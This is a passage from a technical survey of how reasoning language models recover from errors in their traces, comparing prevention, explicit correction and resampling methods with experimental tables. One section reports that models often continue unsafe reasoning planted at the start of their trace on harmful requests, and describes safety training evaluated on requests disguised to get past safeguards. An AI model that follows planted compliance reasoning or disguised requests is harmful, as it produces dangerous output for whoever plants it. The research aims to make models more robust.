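With a per-step error rate of $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$ steps, the chance of finishing without an unrepaired error is 37% if no errors are repaired. Repairing half of the errors raises it to 61%, and so does preventing half of them. Recovery is therefore worth having even if it works no better than prevention. Prevention is unlikely to bring $\epsilon$ to zero, and even a small $\epsilon$ leaves plenty of errors to repair in a long trace.

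Robotics supplies some evidence for this. *RaC* (2025) fine-tuned a partly trained robot's policy on demonstrations in which human operators took over from the robot and showed how to recover and correct the problem. The tasks were hanging up shirts, sealing a container lid, packing a takeaway box and a simulated assembly job. The policy outperformed the previous best method with a tenth of the data-collection time, and its performance rose linearly with the number of recovery manoeuvres it made. The comparison with text is limited, because a robot that puts a dropped shirt back on the table is in much the same situation as before the drop, whereas a false sentence remains in the trace after the solver disputes it.

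*AdvChain* (2025) applies the argument to safety. Its training data contains flawed reasoning steps followed by corrections, on the grounds that a model becomes robust by learning to recover from its own errors rather than by imitating flawless reasoning.

### What a disputing step has to do

The recovery step in the shirt example was "Wait, 4 × 8 is 32, not 40. A quarter of 40 is 10, so the discount is 10 dollars." It identifies the false claim, disputes it with a reason and supplies the correct calculation. Without the reason, the trace would contain two values for the discount and nothing to favour the second. The correct calculation means that the solver doesn't have to redo the sum it just got wrong. A late recovery step also has to withdraw any results that depend on the error, which after step 5 include the price of 32 dollars and the tax of 3.20.

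Even after a complete recovery step, the 8 still affects the probabilities of the numbers that follow, so recovery depends on the solver having learned that text after a "wait" overrides what came earlier.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, measured how far a bare dispute gets. They used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Each trace began with a planted passage of one of four kinds:

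- rambling with no content
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a wrong solution to the question itself, written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model

The solver could continue reasoning after the planted passage. Without a planted passage, every model averaged above 70% accuracy. All four kinds of passage lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original value.

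The experimenters then added "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the planted passage. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points when the passage was a wrong solution or a complete solution to an altered question, and by 2 to 13 points for other kinds of passage. In the first two cases, accuracy still reached at most about half of the solver's accuracy from scratch. Telling the solver in the prompt to look for mistakes and correct them changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. The added sentence disputes the passage but doesn't identify an error or supply a better argument. A step that also did those two things might work much better, but Yang, Lee and colleagues didn't try one.

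Recognising a bad passage was not enough either. When asked directly, the larger models almost always recognised that a passage about an unrelated question was no help, but they often continued from the same passage when it was placed at the start of their own reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model in which the planted text was the first tenth of a passage about an unrelated question. In 28 of them, the model continued the unrelated reasoning. In 29, it stopped at least once to re-examine its work, but checked details of the wrong problem. Size didn't help, as the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest on these short passages.

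Wrong solutions are the closest of the four to an ordinary reasoning error, and the models were poor even at recognizing them. They were much worse at judging whether a given solution was correct than at solving the same problem from scratch.

### How often models recover from planted errors

A single mistake does less damage than a whole wrong solution. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 and put them into the thinking of four models working on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH500. They scored the conclusion of the thinking separately from the final answer.

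The three models distilled from R1 rarely corrected the mistake in their thinking, doing so in fewer than 6% of GSM8K cases. Yet in 55% to 78% of those cases, they gave the right final answer even though their thinking had ended on a wrong one. In one trace, the thinking concludes with 20 dollars, but the final answer is 18 dollars, which is correct. These silent repairs occurred in 41% to 59% of MATH500 cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its thinking more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH500 cases, and repaired it silently in another 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively.

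Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect errors internally without writing anything about them. They argue against memorisation because silent repair also occurred on new problems that had never been public. They also argue that the models weren't simply ignoring the thinking and solving the problem again, because the pattern persisted when the experimenters hid the question and when they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent repair helps someone who wants the answer, but it is no use as training material for recovery because the trace contains no step that disputes the error.

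The models recovered far less often from their own mistakes than from planted ones. At most 1.9% of unaltered traces had wrong thinking followed by a right answer, partly because most of the thinking was right. Among traces whose thinking ended wrong, the recovery rate calculated from the published numbers was between 0% and 11%, depending on the model and the benchmark. These figures exclude mistakes that a model corrected while it was still thinking, since those traces end with correct thinking. The gap is still large, and a likely reason is that planted mistakes usually occur in problems the model can solve, while its own tend to occur in problems it finds hard.

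Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined the effect of difficulty directly. They took a model's correct solutions, altered one step in each, removed everything after it and let the model continue. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks, they inserted false statements, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer. They sorted the results into silent bypass, where the model ignores the altered step and gets the right answer; self-correction, where it points out the error and recovers; and error propagation, where it ends with a wrong answer.

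| Solver | Problems | Accuracy without interference | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
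| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BBH | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BBH | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more on the benchmarks that were harder for the model. The kind of error doesn't explain this, since when Jia and Mu altered numbers in BBH's multi-step arithmetic problems, 64.5% of Gemma's continuations went wrong, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Making the false number more or less extreme changed the rate by at most 4 percentage points. Errors spread far less often in the reasoning model distilled from R1 than in the other two, although Jia and Mu selected its traces somewhat differently.

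The split between bypass and self-correction is much less certain. A language model assigned the labels, and rewording its instructions moved the share of bypass among the correct continuations from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators found that the standard wording overcounted self-correction. They also judged that many BBH answers scored as propagations were correct. In a random sample, they put the propagation rate on BBH at 24% instead of 44%, still above their rates of 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K.

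Jia and Mu used only problems that the solver had already answered correctly, and Phan and colleagues' models could solve at least 83% of the problems they were given. Neither study covers problems like those that Yang and colleagues' solver had failed 128 times. If errors spread more as problems approach the limit of what a solver can do, unaided recovery should be rarer still on such problems.

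Models also tend to follow unsafe reasoning once it is in their trace. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five models distilled from R1 and had the others continue from them on 313 harmful requests. The 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. Conversely, when the least safe model continued from the 32-billion-parameter model's opening, its share of safe responses rose from 14.0% to 51.1%.

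### Training on errors and their corrections

The clearest early experiment on training for recovery is in *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which each step calculates one quantity from others. The usual mistake on such problems is to start calculating a quantity before its inputs are known. Ye and colleagues inserted this mistake at random into correct solutions and followed each one with a special marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step.

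The models trained on these solutions became more accurate than models trained on flawless ones with the same number of training tokens. On one set of problems that needed 23 operations, although the training problems needed at most 15, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when each step had a 50% chance of an inserted error. Lower error rates helped less. Copying a later step of the solution to an earlier place and marking it as an error took little effort and worked nearly as well as carefully constructing a mistake.

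The timing of the training mattered. Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on flawless solutions and fine-tuned it on the new data with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Accuracy didn't significantly improve, and with the smallest add-ons it fell. Fine-tuning all the weights worked but needed about as much data as the original training. Detecting the errors took only a tiny adjustment to the same model, so recovery seems to be a separate skill that is harder to learn.

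These errors are mild, however, because the marker arrives before the model has computed anything. No false number enters the trace, and no argument is needed to show that the step was wrong. The model in the LoRA result had never seen a correction. Qwen3-4B often writes corrections, which suggests that current reasoning models start out better prepared to correct errors.

### Training from failed attempts

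Reinforcement learning can train a model to recover from errors without anyone writing a correction. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) start from problems that the solver nearly always gets right. The solver learns little from these problems under ordinary GRPO, but its rare failures show where it can still go wrong.

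Kim and colleagues took 2,147 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they picked one failed attempt, cut it at nine points from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled continuations from every cut. They kept the prefix whose continuations succeeded closest to half the time, since mixed results give GRPO the strongest signal. They then trained the model to continue from these prefixes and recover on its own, with a reward for the right final answer.

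Training with prefixes from failed attempts raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the prefixes gave 40.7%. Training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty problems worked about as well as using the prefixes, giving 44.0%, or 44.4% with a higher limit on response length.

To test recovery itself, Kim and colleagues had each model continue from 10% to 90% of one of its own wrong responses to 176 problems. All the models did worse as the wrong prefix grew longer, but the one trained on failed prefixes held up best at every length. In the paper's first version, the accuracies with no prefix and with 30% of a response were:

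| Training | No prefix | 30% of a wrong response | 30% of a correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 35.5% | 67.5% |
| Same problems, no failed prefixes | 60.9% | 38.7% | 70.2% |
| New medium-difficulty problems | 63.3% | 40.8% | 73.4% |
| Failed prefixes | 65.2% | 53.7% | 70.2% |

A later version reports smaller losses of 6.5 points for the model trained on failed prefixes and 12.0 for the untrained one when each continues from 30% of a wrong response. The comparison with medium-difficulty problems is the most informative because the two models were about equally accurate overall but differed greatly in how well they recovered from a bad start. The test is not perfectly even, since each model continued from its own mistakes. A prefix of a failed attempt, particularly a short one, may also contain no error.

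In the last column, where the models were given the start of a correct response, the model trained on failed prefixes gained only 5.0 points, compared with 10.0 for the model trained on medium-difficulty problems. Training on failed prefixes had apparently made the model a little too likely to abandon good reasoning.

Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, uses planted openings in a similar way for safety. Some harmful requests come with an opening that reasons towards complying, and some harmless ones with an opening that reasons towards refusing. The reward depends only on the final response, so the solver has to abandon the opening to earn it. Both kinds of opening matter because a solver that saw only the first could do well by refusing everything.

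They trained two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts, 3,000 of them mathematics problems with no planted text. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without planted openings, this training raised safety scores by 12.3% on plainly harmful requests and by 21.0% on requests disguised to get past safeguards. It also raised helpfulness on harmless requests that look suspicious by 7.8%, without reducing mathematical ability. The improvement on disguised requests is the most relevant to deployment because that test contained no planted reasoning, so practice on another model's bad reasoning carried over to traces that the solver wrote entirely by itself.

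### Training on explicit disputing steps

The methods of Kim and Peng reward any route back to a good answer. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains the disputing step itself, in two stages. The first is an existing method called Step-DPO, which works on pairs of steps. After a correct prefix, it raises the probability of the right next step $\tilde{y}_{t^*}$ relative to the wrong one $y_{t^*}$:

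$$\pi(\tilde{y}_{t^*} \mid x, y_{<t^*}) \quad \text{against} \quad \pi(y_{t^*} \mid x, y_{<t^*})$$

This is prevention in the form of a training objective. In the second stage the wrong step is already in the text. Training then favours a stock phrase $d$ that flags the error, followed by the right step, over the next step of the failed attempt:

$$\pi(d, \tilde{y}_{t^*} \mid x, y_{<t^*}, y_{t^*}) \quad \text{against} \quad \pi(y_{t^*+1} \mid x, y_{<t^*}, y_{t^*})$$

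Across seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the first stage alone raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. Both stages together raised it by 1.1 and 0.7. The second stage helped more on 272 undergraduate science problems unlike those used in training, increasing the average gain from 1.3 to 3.8 points. This may be because unfamiliar problems cause more errors and so give the solver more to repair. However, the test is small enough that about three problems change a model's score by a point. Adding GPT-4o's explanation of why the step was wrong improved accuracy slightly further on MATH and GSM8K.

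Models that disputed more of their wrong steps did not get more answers right. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the solver, models trained with two earlier methods, LEMMA and S²R, flagged 50% and 55% of their wrong steps, while the model trained with the two-stage method flagged only 33%. Yet the two-stage model scored 51.0% on MATH, while the other two scored 48.5% and 48.7%, below the untrained model's 50.4%. A solver can evidently learn to write "wait" without getting better at repairing errors.

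### Does recovery training teach models to make errors?

The obvious objection is that a model trained on mistakes may learn to make them. Fine-tuning on a trace with an error and its correction minimises two terms:

$$-\log \pi(y_{t^*} \mid x, y_{<t^*}) \; - \; \log \pi(\tilde{y}_{t^*+1} \mid x, y_{<t^*}, y_{t^*})$$

Training on the second term helps the solver learn to dispute the error, but training on the first makes it more likely to write the error, which in the shirt example is "a quarter of 40 is 8". Masking the first term fixes this by keeping the error in the context without training the solver to produce it.

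Ye and colleagues address the objection most directly, because they trained models with and without masking and counted how often the models retracted a step. With a 20% chance of an inserted error at each step and no masking, the models retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, even on long problems. At 50%, the average rose to between 2 and 4, and masking reduced it. Accuracy was similar with and without masking.

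Their explanation is that a correct step remains the most likely choice when only a fifth of steps have an error inserted. The inserted errors were also random, so no particular mistake became common. A solver's own errors are not random in this way. If it tends to write 8 for a quarter of 40, its training data will contain that mistake many times, and unmasked training would reinforce it. The finding that masking is unnecessary may therefore not apply to traces the solver wrote itself.

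The newer methods avoid the problem by design. Peng and colleagues compute the loss only on tokens after the planted opening. Kim and colleagues put the failed prefix in the prompt. In the second stage of the two-stage method, both options come after the wrong step, so the comparison doesn't reward writing that step. Higher accuracy in these studies is evidence against the objection but doesn't refute it, because a model could make more initial mistakes and still score higher by correcting enough of them. Only Ye and colleagues' counts give evidence about how often a trained model makes mistakes in the first place.

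### Prevention and recovery on the same traces

A direct comparison would make two versions of each failed trace, one with a correction in place of the error and one with the same correction after it, and sample equal numbers of continuations from each. Neither these studies nor Yang and colleagues made this comparison. Mao and colleagues compared only models trained on the two kinds of correction.

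The two-stage method comes nearest in mathematics, because it draws the data for both stages from the same collection of errors. For two versions of Qwen2-7B, one fine-tuned on mathematics and one trained to follow instructions, it is possible to compare each stage alone with both together:

| Training | Mathematics version, MATH | Mathematics version, GSM8K | Instruction version, MATH | Instruction version, GSM8K |
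|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 87.6% | 55.7% | 85.0% |
| Prevention only | 55.3% | 87.6% | 57.1% | 86.2% |
| Recovery only | 53.1% | 87.3% | 53.1% | 85.6% |
| Prevention, then recovery | 55.6% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 86.6% |

Prevention alone did better than recovery alone in all four columns, and on MATH both models did worse with recovery alone than with no training. One recovery figure is uncertain because the paper gives 53.1% for the instruction version on MATH but also puts it 4.1 points below the combined result, which would make it 54.5%. Both figures are below the untrained model's score.

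The comparison is imperfect because the recovery stage used 8,416 examples instead of 10,000, ran for four passes over the data instead of three, and flagged every error with a stock phrase that gave no reason. The order of the results still makes sense, because a step that disputes an error has to end with the right argument, and a solver that can't produce that argument gains little from detecting the error.

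## Resampling: cutting the trace before the error and writing nothing

Prevention and recovery need someone to write a correct step, while resampling needs only a place to cut, such as the end of step 2 in the shirt trace.

### The argument for writing nothing

A solver samples its text at random, so one wrong step doesn't mean that it always gets that step wrong. Prefix values put a limit on how often it does. Let $q$ be the chance that the solver writes the wrong step $y_{t^*}$ after the correct prefix. The value $V$ of the prefix is an average over everything the solver might write next:

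$$V(y_{<t^*}) = q\,V(y_{<t^*}, y_{t^*}) + (1-q)\,V_{\text{other}}$$

In the earlier example, the value was 0.75 after steps 1 and 2 and fell to 0.125 with the wrong step 3. Since $V_{\text{other}}$ can't be more than 1, $q$ is at most 0.25/0.875, or 29%. The solver therefore writes something else at least 71% of the time, and the chance that four new continuations all repeat the error is less than 1%. A corrector who writes "a quarter of 40 is 10" only supplies a step the solver would probably have found anyway.

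Added text can also do harm, because it may be off-policy or false. If the corrector has seen a reference solution, the new step may contain an idea that the solver could not have reached, and the solver may learn to state the idea without the reasoning behind it. With resampling, the solver writes all the new text, so the text is on-policy and contains no information from a reference solution. A misplaced cut does limited damage. If it comes too early, the solver has to redo some correct steps, and if it comes too late, the error stays in the trace.

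All this depends on the solver having a fair chance of getting the step right, so finding the error isn't enough if $q$ is close to 1.

### Locating the error and trying again

Tyen and colleagues (2024) divided self-correction into finding an error and correcting it. They found that language models could correct their errors when told where they were, but could not find them reliably, as Samanta, Magesh and colleagues recount in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026). The success at correcting is not very surprising, because continuing from a correct prefix takes the same abilities as solving the problem in the first place. Samanta and colleagues therefore concentrate on finding the error, and try to make it easier by changing how the solver writes. Their method, Thought-ICS (Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts), works as follows:

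1. The prompt asks the solver for a single observation, calculation or deduction per paragraph. Generation stops at each paragraph break and then resumes from everything written so far, so the solver itself decides where each step ends.
2. A checker judges the final answer. It can be an outside checker that knows the right answer, or the solver itself.
3. If the answer is wrong, the solver sees its steps as a numbered list and names the first one that it can't justify from the problem and the earlier steps. It must not solve the problem again, and it must look for the step that derailed the reasoning, which may come well before the failure becomes visible.
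4. The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the solver continues from what remains. The cycle can repeat up to ten times.

In one example, Qwen2.5-32B was given the problem of finding the distance between two parallel lines. It correctly found a vector connecting them, but in step 3 it projected this vector onto an arbitrary perpendicular direction, which doesn't generally give the distance. The solver first identified step 4 as the error, so it kept step 3, used another perpendicular direction and got another wrong answer. In the next round it identified step 3 as the error, switched to the standard formula for the distance from a point to a line, and got the right answer, 7.

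Samanta and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on 540 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. With an outside checker, the method raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of this gain is luck, because half of the problem sets are multiple-choice, and a model that can retry until the checker accepts its answer will sometimes guess correctly. But on the three mathematics sets without answer options, the published scores still show gains of 12 to 24 points.

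These gains don't show that keeping the prefix is better than starting again. Samanta and colleagues compare the method with a majority vote over ten fresh attempts, but the vote doesn't use the checker. Ten fresh attempts with the same checker would be a fairer baseline, which they don't report. Keeping the prefix did use about 30% fewer tokens than complete new attempts would have.

Much of the gain depended on the outside checker. When the solver judged its own answers, the average gain fell to about 3 or 4 points. It corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first, but changed 3.9% of those that were right to wrong ones.

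To measure how well the solvers located errors, Samanta and colleagues had three Claude models mark the first error in each trace. They call a prefix clean if the cut falls at or before that error. Solvers produced clean prefixes in 65.5% of cases when the steps were numbered, and in 47.5% when they had to quote the passage containing the error from continuous text. Quotation did worse mainly because 27% of attempts failed, usually by quoting words that were not in the trace, while fewer than 1% of step numbers were unusable. Where both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters cut too late in 25% of cases with numbered steps and 30% with quotations. Smaller models showed no clear benefit from numbering.

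Continuations from clean prefixes were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as continuations from prefixes that still contained the error. This probably overstates the benefit of cutting before the error, because a solver that understands a problem is more likely both to locate the error correctly and to solve the problem.

### Training with resets

In May 2026, the same group made resampling part of reinforcement learning. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, call a return to an earlier point in a trace a reset. For each training problem, their method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), does the following:

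1. The solver attempts the problem until it fails once. The failed trace becomes the seed, and four other attempts form an ordinary GRPO group.
2. The solver reads the seed as a numbered list and names the first wrong step, $s$, following much the same instructions as in Thought-ICS.
3. The system keeps the steps before $s$, and the solver writes four continuations from them.
4. Each continuation gets an advantage $A_i$, calculated as in GRPO within the group of four.
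5. The update trains the solver on the continuations and leaves out the shared prefix. The ordinary group trains on whole attempts as usual.

If $z_i$ is the $i$-th continuation and $T_i$ is its length in tokens, the loss for the second group is

$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi(z_{i,t} \mid x, y_{<s}, z_{i,<t})$$

Suppose the seed is the failed shirt trace and the solver correctly names step 3. If three of the four continuations reach 33 dollars and one writes 8 again, each correct continuation gets an advantage of +0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75, before division by the standard deviation. The penalty applies only to text from step 3 onwards, whereas ordinary GRPO would also penalise steps 1 and 2. This addresses the credit assignment problem because the four continuations differ only after the cut.

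Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) is the same method, except that it cuts the trace at a random step. Comparing the two shows what the solver's choice of step contributes.

Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 Olympiad problems, with about eight attempts per problem for every method, and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks with Qwen and six with OLMo. A selection of the scores, averaged over three training runs, shows how uneven the gains were:

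| Solver | Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Olympiad problems | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | StrategyQA | 71.4% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CommonsenseQA | 65.8% | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Physics | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | StrategyQA | 55.0% | 62.0% | 68.1% | 66.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | CommonsenseQA | 72.2% | 72.3% | 56.9% | 74.8% |
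| OLMo-3-7B | Physics | 45.4% | 42.3% | 33.9% | 54.5% |

The large gains are on physics and common-sense questions, although the models trained only on mathematics. On Olympiad problems, the kind they trained on, no method improved Qwen. Samanta and colleagues interpret the gains elsewhere as generalisation. But it's odd that better credit assignment on Olympiad problems would help on other kinds of question and not on those, so part of the gain may come from something other than better reasoning, such as more reliable formatting of answers. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points for Qwen's physics score with SRPO and 25.7 points for OLMo's CommonsenseQA score with RRPO.

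A test on programming is more convincing because the gain appeared on the problems used for training. Samanta and colleagues trained OLMo on 383 problems from LiveCodeBench and evaluated it on the same problems with different unit tests. SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times as fast as GRPO and RRPO, and its final pass rate was higher. SRPO took about 1.5 times as long to train over the same number of steps, partly because the continuations can't begin until an attempt has failed.

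Resampling, like ordinary GRPO, works poorly when the solver hardly ever succeeds. At the first update in the programming test, only 3.9% of continuations from the shared prefixes succeeded. In 87.5% of the groups, all four continuations had the same outcome, usually failure, so those groups gave no training signal. By the eleventh and last update, the success rate had risen to 12.5% and the share of groups with no signal had fallen to 65.6%.

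With a budget of eight attempts, splitting them evenly between fresh attempts and continuations gave better results on most benchmarks than running eight continuations from one prefix or four from each of two prefixes.

### What a perfect locator would be worth

Samanta and colleagues prove how much knowing where to reset would help. They study an idealised algorithm that returns to earlier prefixes, tries alternative next steps, estimates how much each would help, and shifts the solver slightly towards the best ones. A prefix counts as improvable if some next step would raise the expected reward by at least $\tau$ compared with the solver's usual behaviour, and $p$ is the share of the prefixes the solver visits that are improvable.

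One version of the algorithm returns to random prefixes. The other has an oracle that recognises improvable prefixes, and it samples and changes the solver's behaviour only there. For a single update, the theorem gives these guarantees:

| Where the algorithm resets | Samples sufficient | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random prefixes | $\dfrac{N_0}{\tau^2 p^2}$ | $\dfrac{\tau^2 p^2}{8HR}$ |
| Improvable prefixes | $\dfrac{N_0}{\tau^2}$ | $\dfrac{\tau^2 p}{16HR}$ |

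Here $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt, $R$ is the largest possible reward for a step, and $N_0$ is the same in both rows. If 5% of prefixes are improvable, the oracle reduces the number of samples by a factor of $1/0.05^2 = 400$ and makes the guaranteed gain per update $1/(2 \times 0.05) = 10$ times as large, or 20 times without the constants 8 and 16.

Random resets measure the average improvement over all prefixes. If 95% of prefixes contribute almost nothing, that average is only a twentieth of the improvement at the others, and detecting an effect 20 times smaller against the same noise takes 20² = 400 times as many samples. The larger gain comes from changing the solver only at improvable prefixes, which makes it safe to take bigger steps. The saving applies only to the compute-heavy continuations, because the algorithm must still query the oracle on about 20 prefixes to find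 each improvable one.

The theorem assumes that the oracle never makes a mistake, but the locator in SRPO makes many. In the programming test, Samanta and colleagues compared its choices with those of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the cuts came too late, leaving the error in the prefix. At least one of the four continuations succeeded for 28.7% of clean prefixes and 16.3% of those that still contained the error.

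A second assumption matters more for the choice between resampling and replacement. The idealised algorithm picks the next step uniformly from a finite list, so it eventually tries every possible step, however unlikely the solver would be to write it. SRPO draws the next step from the solver, so resampling from an improvable prefix will fail if the solver almost never writes the excellent step that makes it improvable. The theorem shows the value of finding the right prefix, but not that the solver is likely to write a good step from it.

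### Conflicting results from the same group

Yang and colleagues tested resampling twice as a control for their replacement steps and got opposite results. Each row below shows the number of problems with at least one success.

| Solver | Who located the error | Earlier failures per problem | Fresh attempt | Resampling | Replacement step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e3-1.7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 98 of 235 | 120 of 235 | 145 of 235 |
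| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | the solver, with a reference solution | 128 | 40 of 334 | 31 of 334 | 80 of 334 |

In the earlier test, with e3-1.7B, cutting the trace in the right place accounted for 22 of the 47 additional problems solved compared with fresh attempts. Accuracy rose from 0.97% with fresh attempts to 2.37% with resampling and 3.72% with a replacement. In the main test, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, resampling solved fewer problems than fresh attempts did, and accuracy fell from 0.0984% to 0.0726%.

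The drop from 40 to 31 may be chance. If there were 128 attempts per problem, as the printed accuracies suggest, the experiment produced only about 42 successful fresh attempts and 31 successful continuations. Counts this small could easily differ by 11 even if the two methods were equally good. The result is better evidence that keeping the prefix didn't help than that it did harm. The replacement's 1.56% accuracy differs by far too much to be explained by chance.

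### How often regeneration repeats the answer

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, without looking for an error, and had the model write the rest again. They tested five reasoning models on four mathematics and science benchmarks. The rates below cover problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

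Wrong answers recurred in 14% to 62% of regenerations, depending on the model and benchmark. The rate was highest for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 and below half in 17 of the 20 settings. Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones in every setting, at rates from 45% to 96%.

These figures measure repeated answers, not repeated errors, and a model can make the same mistake but end with a different wrong number. Many of the traces probably also contained the error before the cut, which gave the model little chance to avoid it. But cutting at the error doesn't solve the problem either. In the Thought-ICS experiments with an outside checker, about 40% of the new answers on problems that needed more than one round matched the original wrong answer.

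Repetition does less harm if the solver gets several tries. If each continuation has an independent 60% chance of repeating the error, four continuations will all repeat it only 13% of the time. But at 99%, they will all repeat it 96% of the time. An average of 40% can hide the difference between problems where the solver quickly finds another route and problems where it almost never does.

Iwase and colleagues use the difference between right and wrong answers to choose an answer when no checker is available. Their method, prefix consistency, gives extra weight in a majority vote to answers that come back. It can find the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a share $\pi_c$ of attempts is correct, and correct and wrong answers come back at rates $r_C$ and $r_W$. An attempt whose answer changes gives one equal vote to each side, so only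 repeated answers decide the result. With enough attempts, the correct answer wins if

$$\pi_c\, r_C > (1-\pi_c)\, r_W$$

For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of science Olympiad problems, $r_C$ was 66.0% and $r_W$ was 22.3%. At those rates, the correct answer would need to appear in just over 25% of attempts to win, compared with more than half in an ordinary majority vote. Across the 20 settings, the method typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting to reach almost the same accuracy. So regeneration is useful for recognising a doubtful answer even when it doesn't correct that answer.

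### What could explain the difference

The two tests by Yang and colleagues differed in several ways, so no single cause is certain, but the difficulty of the problems is a plausible one. Fresh attempts in the earlier test were about ten times as likely to succeed as in the main test. On problems that the solver almost never gets right, resampling returns it to the point where it lacked the idea, without supplying that idea. If the solver has a 0.1% chance of writing the step it needs, 32 continuations will include that step only 3% of the time, whereas a replacement always includes it.

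How accurately the error is located may matter too. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model than the four-billion-parameter solver that located its own errors in the main test, although that solver could see a reference solution. In the Thought-ICS experiments, 66% of Qwen2.5-7B's cuts came after the first error and so left it in the prefix, compared with only 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Replacements worked well from the same cuts in the main test, perhaps because a new step that supplies the key idea can steer the solver past a mistake in the prefix, while resampling adds nothing to counter it.

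A prefix with no false statements can also be a bad place to continue from. For example, choosing a hopeless method isn't a critical error by Yang and colleagues' definition. If the solver follows such a method for 50 steps before it writes something false, cutting at the false statement keeps all 50 steps. The solver will then probably continue with the same method, while a fresh attempt might start with a better one, so a prefix without errors could be worse than no prefix. This is a reason to learn where to cut from how often continuations succeed instead of looking for the first false step.

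The Thought-ICS experiments include a more direct test of whether to write nothing. In one version without an outside checker, Samanta and colleagues kept the prefix the same but added the solver's own check of the failed trace, and its comments on where the error was, to the prompt before it continued. The usual objections to added text don't apply, because the solver wrote these comments itself and they contained no hidden solution. The gain in accuracy rose from 12.0 to 22.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, from 8.1 to 15.9 for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 1.5 to 3.7 for Qwen2.5-32B. The comments didn't help the smallest models, and Llama-3B went from a gain of 3.1 points to a loss of 0.4. The GPT-OSS models were also the best at judging their own answers, so a solver seems to benefit from a note about what went wrong only if the note is usually right.

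## Where to intervene in a failed trace

Prevention, recovery and resampling all require choosing a position in the trace. Most of the experiments so far used the first critical error, but other ways of choosing the position can lead to a different step in the same trace.

### One trace, several possible locations

Suppose a solver must count the ways to share 10 identical coins among four children so that each child gets at least one. The answer is 84. The table shows a failed attempt with invented prefix values, each based on 20 continuations. The empty prefix has a value of 0.70.

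| Step | What the solver writes | Prefix value after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coins are identical, so only the number each child gets matters. | 0.70 |
| 2 | I give every child one coin, which leaves 6 to share freely. | 0.90 |
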